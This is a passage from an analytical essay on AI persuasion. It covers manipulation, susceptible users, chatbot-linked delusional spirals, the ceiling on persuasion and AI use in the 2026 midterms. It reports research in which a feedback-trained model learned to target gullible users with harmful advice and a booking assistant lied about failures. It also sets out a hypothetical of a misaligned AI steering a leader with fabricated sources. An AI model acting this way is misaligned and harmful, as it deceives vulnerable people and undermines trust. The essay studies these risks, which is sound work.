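An assistant that meets these conditions and makes an honest mistake may do harm, but it hasn't manipulated anyone. As with selected facts, influence becomes manipulation when it depends on the user not knowing something that would end their trust. For example, a health assistant might be accurate about symptoms but quietly steer people towards the treatment that costs its owner, an insurance company, the least. If it told them about the owner's interest, they could discount its advice or ask a doctor. Discouraging second opinions, or using flattery or guilt to keep people from leaving, is also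 manipulation, because it makes it harder for them to find out whether their trust is justified.

Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. This should work fairly well against a slant that reaches millions of users, but much less well against one that an assistant used only on one senior official.

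## People who are unusually easy to influence

Average effects can hide the people most at risk. An average shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale of belief could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that one person in twenty went from complete rejection to complete conviction and nobody else moved.

Researchers could distinguish these two cases by the spread of the scores, but they could easily miss rarer susceptibility. If one person in 1,000 moved by 100 points, the average would rise by only a tenth of a point, and an experiment with 1,000 participants would have a 37% chance of including no such person (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Comparing subgroups helps only if researchers know which trait to look for. If susceptible people were equally common among young and old, and on the left and right, all those groups would show the same small average change.

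### Who is easier to move

In the contests between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues divided listeners by 14 demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 overlapping groups. In 45 of these groups, the AI had a statistically significant lead over the human persuaders, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two traits clearly changed the size of the lead. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less and 3.7 among those who agreed more, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

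These figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not how easily each group changed its mind. If the AI and the humans had each moved one group by 20 points, the AI's lead in that group would have been zero. All the listeners had also volunteered to discuss politics with a stranger, so the results are weak evidence about people in a crisis.

Evidence about people who are unusually easy to influence comes mostly from records of ordinary AI use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They also rated four conditions that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability (including mental health crises, major life changes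 and social isolation).

The risk mostly rose with the severity of each condition. Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. Attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority were most strongly linked to these signs. This fits the Italian experiment in which people who trusted language models more reported changing their opinions more. But the classifier judged the conditions and the harm from the same conversation, so a remark such as "you know better than me" could have raised both ratings.

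The effect of age is harder to assess. According to the review *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, more than 70% of teenagers use generative AI and half trust it. Teenagers are therefore heavily exposed to AI, but this doesn't show that a given conversation influences them more than it would an adult.

### Training that singles out the susceptible

A model can learn to find susceptible people even if no developer wants it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from users simulated by another AI, which gave replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

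In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. When only 2% of users gave such rewards, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or dependent. The result also held when the descriptions differed in other ways.

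This behaviour earned more approval than treating everyone alike, and it was hard to detect. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding safety examples to the training data barely helped, even when they made up three quarters of it. In another setting, filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

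No real person took part, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. Later evidence suggests that the incentive, at least, is real. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. Even a preference model (an AI that scores replies during training) built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier reply. These findings show that developers can't rely on users to mark down the replies that harm them, though they don't show that any commercial model has learned to single people out.

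### Chatbots that fed delusions

The most serious reported harms involve delusions, beliefs that people keep despite evidence against them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. By late 2025 the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

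*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them, using an AI to label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romance or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

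These people were not a random sample, since the researchers were looking for harmed users and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs can be used to describe what happens in a spiral, but not to estimate how often spirals happen. The problem also seems to affect newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still produced the kinds of replies that had accompanied the spirals.

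### How common the problem is

Three groups have published rates, but each counted something different. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre for cases in which chatbot use had worsened psychosis (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026).

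| Source | What they counted | Rate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | Includes people whom the chatbot did not harm |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with a severe risk of distorting beliefs | 0.076% | Counts conversations, not people, and risks more than actual harm |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose notes recorded psychosis-worsening chatbot use | 0.013% (28 people) | Misses cases that clinicians did not ask about or write down |

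The first two rates are nearly identical only by coincidence, because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. Bergson and colleagues' rate is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, so comparing it with OpenAI's estimates means little, although they thought the two agreed.

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT, and some may not have been ill at all. As OpenAI points out, even a very accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one user in 10,000 had the condition and the test wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, at least ten in eleven flagged users would be healthy. The number of people chatbots have made delusional could therefore be far below 560,000, though the hospital records probably undercount it.

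### Whether the chatbot was the cause

A delusion that develops during heavy chatbot use might have developed anyway. People have long built technology into their delusions. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. A developing illness may also lead someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot. The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the reported cases can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

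The hospital records suggest that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and brought on new ones in only three. In another six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a man in his thirties had become manic after taking drugs and a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

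Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. People may therefore be at particular risk early in an illness. The 28 patients had a median age of 27.5, but psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so this isn't good evidence that youth itself makes people more susceptible. Twenty-four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model had a documented sycophancy problem, but the timing is only weak evidence that it contributed, because more people were also using chatbots by then.

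Plaintiffs are asking courts to decide whether chatbots caused harm in individual cases. Seven lawsuits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing harms that included delusions and suicide, and Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT deepened a man's delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a case alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. These are one side's claims and don't establish what caused the harm.

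OpenAI has responded by changing its models. It estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A spiral can also develop through messages that each look harmless, and OpenAI calls recognising risks that emerge over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

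### How a careful reasoner can spiral

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even an ideal Bayesian reasoner, someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In one version of their example, a user starts out 50% sure that a vaccine is safe, which it is. In each round she states an opinion chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.

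The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may misstate the evidence to do so. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) in one direction or the other. After 12 more reports against the vaccine than for it, her odds that it is dangerous are about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), which is past the 99% certainty that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

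One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy it tested. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the number of spirals but didn't stop them, and the model's own figures show why. Suppose every reply is sycophantic but true. When the user says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, so she hears a fact against the vaccine 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says it is safe, she hears one only if both pieces point to danger, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If *p* is her belief that the vaccine is dangerous, the chance that the next fact counts against it is:

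0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

At the start, when *p* is 0.5, this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once *p* passes about 0.71, the figure is more than 50%, and the true facts she hears tend to push her further from the truth. Hearing three more misleading facts than helpful ones is enough to raise *p* past that point.

This user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore added a user who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She spiralled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could spot the flattery more easily and discounted it. Flattery that used only true facts misled her more often than flattery that included lies, probably because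 it was harder to detect.

Probability theory limits how often this informed user can become confident of something false. Let *a* be the chance that she becomes 99% sure of danger when the vaccine is safe, and *b* the chance that she does when it is dangerous. She starts out considering the two cases equally likely, so if her probabilities are sound, *b* / (*a* + *b*) must be at least 0.99. Since *b* can't be more than 1, *a* can't be more than about 1%. This limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, so the rate could be higher at some of them. The "ideal Bayesians" of the title can therefore spiral, but the very high rates in the model come from misplaced trust. Even a 1% rate would be serious for a product with a billion users.

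The model also leaves out everyone else in the user's life. For 100 rounds, she hears about the vaccine only from the chatbot, whereas most people would also hear about it from friends or a doctor. The model therefore best fits people who, like Torres, have cut themselves off from other people.

### Whether only irrational people are at risk

The medical evidence offers some support for the idea that only irrational people are at risk, but it comes from a search of mental health patients' records. Of the 28 patients whom Bergson and colleagues identified, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Most mental health patients would have such a history whether or not they used chatbots, and the search would have missed people like Torres unless they had sought care at that medical centre.

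The claim also explains nothing if a person's delusion is the only evidence that they were irrational. To be useful, it has to let us identify people at risk before they come to harm, but the known risk factors don't divide the population neatly. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions develop when a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Some vulnerabilities are temporary. A bereavement, a drug or a week without sleep could make someone susceptible who would have been safe a month earlier.

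Noticing a chatbot's flattery doesn't reliably protect people either. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. Mental illness probably raises the risk considerably, but a healthy person who trusts the wrong source and hears little else can also be badly misled.

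### From some people to anyone

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes much further. It treats these cases as clear evidence that existing AI can "hack" people, and expects that smarter models will be able to do the same to people with no mental illness. If the essay is right, chatbot-linked delusions are an early form of superhuman persuasion.

The cases don't support this, because nobody chose the victims or the beliefs in advance. The delusions appeared in a small fraction of a very large number of users, and often grew from ideas the users brought to the conversation. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model isn't designed to promote any particular belief. When every reply is sycophantic, its users are as likely to become certain of the truth as of the falsehood, depending on which opinion they happened to express first.

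In the model, a chatbot with a target belief would be more persuasive than one without. If it lied in every reply, it would need only 12 rounds to make the trusting user 99% sure of anything she had started out 50% sure of. Real people are much harder to persuade. Even the most successful AI model in the conspiracy experiments raised average belief by only 23 points, among people who already half believed the theory. More capable models might do better, but we can't tell from the delusion cases how much better.

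A persuader that doesn't need to convince anyone in particular can succeed even if nearly everyone resists. If one user in 100,000 were willing to do what a chatbot asked, a service with 800 million users would have 8,000 such people. An AI seeking human helpers could look for them among its users, but one that needed a particular official's consent would have to persuade that official.

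## How far above human skill persuasion could go

An AI that needs a particular official's consent can't look for somebody easier to convince, so it matters a lot how persuasive AI could become with ordinary or even wary people. Models have already beaten champion debaters in short text chats, but only by about five points on a 100-point scale. Later systems could win by much more if human persuaders are held back mostly by their own limits, such as slow typing, poor memory and too little practice, because a machine can overcome those. If the main obstacle is the listener's resistance, even a far more capable persuader won't get much further.

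### How good the best human was

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate persuasive effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters in their first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 in those experiments. People within each group also seemed similarly persuasive, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so roughly two thirds were within 0.7 points of their group's average.

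That would be strange for a skill that people spend years learning, but the estimates are much less precise than they look. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and listeners' reactions vary for many reasons that have nothing to do with the persuader. Suppose the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 18 of them then has a standard error of 4.7 points (20 / √18), so a very high average is mostly luck. The statistical model allows for this by pulling each person's score towards the group's average, and keeps only this share of the difference:

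0.7² / (0.7² + 4.7²) = 0.02

If a debater's listeners moved 10 points more than the group's average, that debater's estimate would be only 0.2 points above the average. The coached debaters averaged 9.7 points, so the top estimate of 9.9 is only slightly above that average and is almost no guide to how good the best of them really was.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran the analysis without this adjustment. Only three of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly higher than the AI's, while chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as good as the AI. It is therefore unlikely that any of these people was really more persuasive than the AI. But the data are so noisy that a true standard deviation of two points could easily be estimated as 0.7, and if it were two, about one coached debater in 50 would be as persuasive as the AI. The published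 estimate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI is probably too confident.

Beating the best human was fairly easy in this format because everyone had to type from scratch. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. Its advantage had come mostly from presenting more information faster, and it may have been no better than the debaters at judging what a particular listener needed to hear. Still, the result suggests that people had not already reached the limit of how persuasive a text chat can be.

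### Diminishing returns from saying more

The AI can't keep extending its lead just by writing more. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, three times as many as the slowed one's 12, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a logarithmic relationship, in which each tripling of claims adds about the same number of points. If that relationship held at higher numbers of claims, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims per conversation.

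The AI already writes about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words each). Few people would read three times as many, which would take 24 minutes at a typical 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes in total.

Making models bigger has also brought diminishing returns. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2025, single messages from the largest models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of the size. Large further gains would probably have to come from choosing better arguments or going beyond a single chat.

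### More practice than any human could have

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that there is plenty of room to choose better persuasion strategies. He suggests that some strategies, like a complicated engine, work well only after a lot of testing and adjustment. A persuader might learn that a certain kind of person becomes flustered by a particular philosophical question and is then more open to a related request a week later. No human has enough conversations with similar people to discover this, but an AI could have millions.

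A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a persuader wants to know which of two strategies works better, when the true difference is 1 point and single conversations again vary by 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed for each strategy is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 1)² ≈ 6,300

One comparison therefore takes about 12,500 conversations. The professional canvassers in the contests had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so even with perfect records, a typical canvasser could hardly have made one such comparison. Human persuaders may be alike partly because none of them can find out what works.

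An AI developer could pay for far more practice conversations than the 2025 experiments used. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats, enough for about 2,400 comparisons. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from about 56,000 conversations. Its gains were modest, but nobody has published an attempt with hundreds of times more data.

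Barnes also explains why the practice might be less useful than it sounds. People's answers just after a conversation are easy to collect, but may not reflect what they really believe or will still believe a month later. In the contests, about 15% of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up. If the difference between two strategies faded as much, from 1 point to 0.15, detecting it would take about 44 times as many conversations (1 / 0.15²). The same $100 million would then pay for about 54 comparisons, not counting the cost of finding everyone again. Barnes expects this problem to ease once people talk to the same AI regularly, because its owner can watch their opinions change.

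An AI could also practise on simulated people. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested a version of this idea in simple decision tasks. They trained one neural network to predict people's choices and a second to steer those predicted choices towards a target, then used the second network on real people. In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. The network had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but it could decide when each reward was available. People chose the target option well over half the time.

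The participants couldn't see the pattern, so knowing that something was trying to influence them might not have helped much. But they had only two options and no strong reason to prefer either. Simulating someone's response to an argument about their pension or religion is much harder, and a persuader trained on a poor simulation would learn to convince the simulation rather than the person. The tiny benefit of personal information in political chats suggests that models were not yet very good at turning facts about a person into better arguments.

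### Evolved resistance

Perhaps the best reason to expect a low ceiling is that people evolved among others who wanted to influence them. Barnes argues that our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and suffered when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar argument in *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people would have stopped listening to others if listening had usually harmed them. Instead, they evolved to compare what they hear with what they already believe, and to consider who is speaking.

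Attempts to find a way past these defences have mostly failed. The best-known is MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, although Barnes's impression is that the CIA did not run it very carefully. She adds that people have long been able to fake photographs, and that this has not done much harm.

Evolution may have made humans better at persuasion as well as at resisting it. Machines easily surpass us at long division, which isn't surprising, because skill at it did little for our ancestors. Winning allies mattered a great deal to them, so the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit. But evolution could only work with human brains and human lives. It never produced anyone who could remember a million conversations, so our defences have never faced such a persuader and could fail against one.

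Barnes's conclusion is also narrow. She expects that people won't easily change *important actions* after *short* interactions with someone they *don't trust*. An assistant that somebody has used happily for a year is no longer a stranger, and changing one's mind about returning the Parthenon Marbles isn't an important action for most people. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points in one conversation, but the participants had nothing to lose by believing them. The evolutionary argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could talk a wary stranger out of their savings in ten minutes, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that people have come to trust.

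Barnes thinks it is hard to induce a chosen belief in someone, but she also suggests that feelings about whom to trust might be easier to exploit, and that this could be part of how cults work. This is speculative, and nobody has shown that an AI could exploit these feelings in people in general.

### Better than the best politician

Linch asks readers to imagine superhuman persuasion as an AI that clearly outdoes the most successful politicians and diplomats, such as Clinton and Zhou, or the founder of a great religion, such as Muhammad. These people left many listeners unmoved but still gained enormous influence, so an AI that was better at the same things could gain a lot of influence without getting past anyone's evolved defences. Much of the disagreement about whether persuasion has a ceiling comes from imagining it as a kind of hypnosis instead.

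*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes one way an AI might persuade better than any human. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them why. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who turned the weak post of Democratic leader in the US Senate into a powerful one. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and persuaded senators to swap committee seats so that they ended up with ones they valued more. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but they accepted his deals because the deals were good.

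The number of possible deals grows very quickly with the number of people. Among the 96 senators of Johnson's early years as leader, there were 4,560 pairs who might trade, and 285,760 three-way exchanges in which each person gives something to the next. Johnson could consider only a small fraction of these. An AI could check all of them if it knew what everyone wanted. Learning that would be the hard part. The AI might also solve some people's problems itself, without finding anyone for them to trade with.

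Suspicion offers little protection against a good offer, because accepting it is sensible. The danger comes from the combined effect of many such deals. Binder points out that everyone might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but each person who turns down a deal loses its benefits and hardly slows the AI down. Rival AI systems could limit its power by making better offers, but he fears that a small lead could grow, because more influence leads to better deals. This kind of dealmaking involves persuasion, even though Johnson's power came partly from the favours he could deliver. He had to find the deals and convince people to accept them, and an AI could be much better than he was at both.

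A single system could also influence someone through many apparently separate sources. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical political leader who gradually turns against a trusted adviser. Over a month, the leader sees a think tank report with fabricated evidence against the adviser and a flood of partly synthetic emails from constituents. When the leader asks an AI for the other side, it gives only weak arguments.

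People are right to trust a conclusion more when independent sources agree on it. Suppose a leader is 50% sure that an adviser's judgement is poor, and each source is right 70% of the time. If three independent sources all say the judgement is poor, the leader should become 93% sure, because the odds become (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. If one AI is behind all three, they should count for no more than a single source, which would make the leader at most 70% sure. A human conspiracy could also fake independent agreement, but it would need many people to keep a secret.

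Some evidence suggests that experiments understate what models can already do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI's contractors rated written arguments, GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The model posed in these posts as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The comparison is rough, because a contractor's rating isn't the same as a changed mind, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. But the freedom to lie plausibly helped, and ethical experiments rarely allow such lies.

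The ceiling on persuasion is probably quite low for a single text chat between strangers, where the listener's time and patience soon run out. It is probably much higher for a persuader with months to work, many channels to use and something valuable to offer. Both are judgements, since nobody has measured an AI against a great politician or dealmaker.

### How the forecasts have fared

In 2021, Barnes gave a 15% chance to the highly competent persuader and 30% each to the companion and the assistant. Her forecasts can't be scored yet, because nobody has announced the $100 million effort they assume or run her tests.

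The evidence so far favours the less dramatic forecasts. Many people now ask assistants about things they can't check, and some grow attached to AI companions. But no study has shown a companion changing its user's opinions as much as a partner would. Nothing comes close to meeting the first test, which is that half of the people warned that an AI may be lying would still trust it above every other source. Barnes was right about the underlying technology. When GPT-3 was the best-known model, she expected conversational AI to be well developed within about five years.

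In 2023, Sam Altman predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. That has come true only if persuasion in a short text chat counts. He gave no date or definition, so it would be hard to prove him wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, objects that success in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. In December 2026, Linch wrote that recent evidence of AI speeding up AI research had made him think superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research.

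The clearest prediction of a low ceiling is in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some tasks, including persuasion, have a high "irreducible error" because chance plays a large part in the result, and that trained humans are already close to the limit at these tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

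The last condition is important. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that persuasion tests usually require no sacrifice from participants, or ask for something small that people often do willingly, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. The same objection applies to the later contests. Stating a new opinion about the monarchy requires no sacrifice, and giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children does the giver little harm. The AI's victories therefore don't refute the prediction.

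The quiz contest is a closer test, because people earned money for correct answers and Claude was better than paid humans at talking them into wrong ones. But the paid humans were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the correct answer, and it is unclear whether the prediction covers people who act against their interests because they were misled, as most fraud victims do.

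The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that human limits on speed are irrelevant in most areas, yet speed seems to have decided the text contests. Trained humans were also clearly below the limit of what was possible in those contests. They may still be close to the limit when the listener has a lot to lose, because such a listener has more reason to check claims and refuse, and offering more facts per minute might not do much to overcome that.

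Neither author appears to have revised the prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that parts of their framework might eventually need revision, but not in the foreseeable future. In a July keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

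Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower AI progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason not to assume too confidently that AI persuasion has a low ceiling, but it is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because developers can check a program or a proof in minutes, whereas it may take months to find out whether somebody has really changed their mind.

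## From experiments to elections, campaigns and daily life

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion had changed election results, in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and on social media, and found almost none. One might expect some by now if AI systems can beat champion debaters at changing strangers' minds. The most likely explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to listen to an AI, and most people elsewhere haven't.

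### Experiments during real campaigns

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues came closest to testing AI persuasion in an election. In a study published in *Nature*, they had people talk to chatbots about the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly matched each of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's own views.

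The chatbots slightly strengthened support among people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate, and had a larger effect on people who had opposed that candidate. The results in Canada and Poland were similar. The Spokesman-Review quotes a voter who leaned towards Harris. After a chatbot praised Trump for keeping his promises, the voter replied, "I should have been more open-minded about Trump."

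Tadepalli says these effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. But Chen and colleagues point out that the figures for ads came from earlier experiments with different participants, so the comparison is indirect. In addition, Lin and colleagues measured how people intended to vote, not how they voted.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant, but they had also agreed to listen to it. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

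### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI in the 2026 midterms than ever before, mostly on advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). After the election, Deck reported that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Rogelberg reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

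The Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

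Tadepalli also argues that if AI ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI ads were a small part of the campaign. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3% of it. Even if AI had doubled the persuasive effect of every dollar spent on those ads, that would have been like raising total ad spending by less than 3%, which is too small a change to detect in an election result. Polls can also miss by four points for other reasons, such as which voters agree to answer them.

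The ads are also a poor test of how persuasive an AI is in conversation, which is what the experiments measured. A 30-second video can't answer a viewer's objections, whether or not AI made it. The midterms do show that AI ads were not decisive.

### A million text messages

Some campaigns did use AI to converse with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. The campaign supplies approved material, and the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

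Few voters reply. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, as Tadepalli relates. Take the middle of that range, 15%, and suppose a campaign texts a million voters:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.15 = 2,550 long conversations

Suppose also that each conversation has the full persuasive effect of 12.9 points that AI achieved in the policy contests. The average shift among everyone the campaign texted is then:

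(2,550 × 12.9) / 1,000,000 = 0.03 points

In follow-up surveys several months later, only 1.9 points of the original effect remained, which would reduce the average shift to 0.005 points. Much less of the effect would fade if a campaign texted people the day before the vote, but the campaign would still reach only about one voter in 400.

The real effect could be smaller, because voters who spend an hour texting a campaign's chatbot may already support the candidate, or may enjoy arguing and have no intention of changing their minds. It could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out any effect of shorter exchanges.

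Companies that sell the service report better response rates. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at one of them, Vector Political, says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At the top of both ranges, texting a million voters would produce 20,000 longer conversations and an average shift of 0.26 points. That could matter in a very close race, but the company has an incentive to report high rates. It also says it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

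An experiment on Facebook produced a similarly low rate. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentator's summary of an August 2026 feature in *Science*, describes how researchers at Yale advertised a small payment for talking to an AI about politics. Despite the payment, only 73 of the 8,000 people the ads reached (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages.

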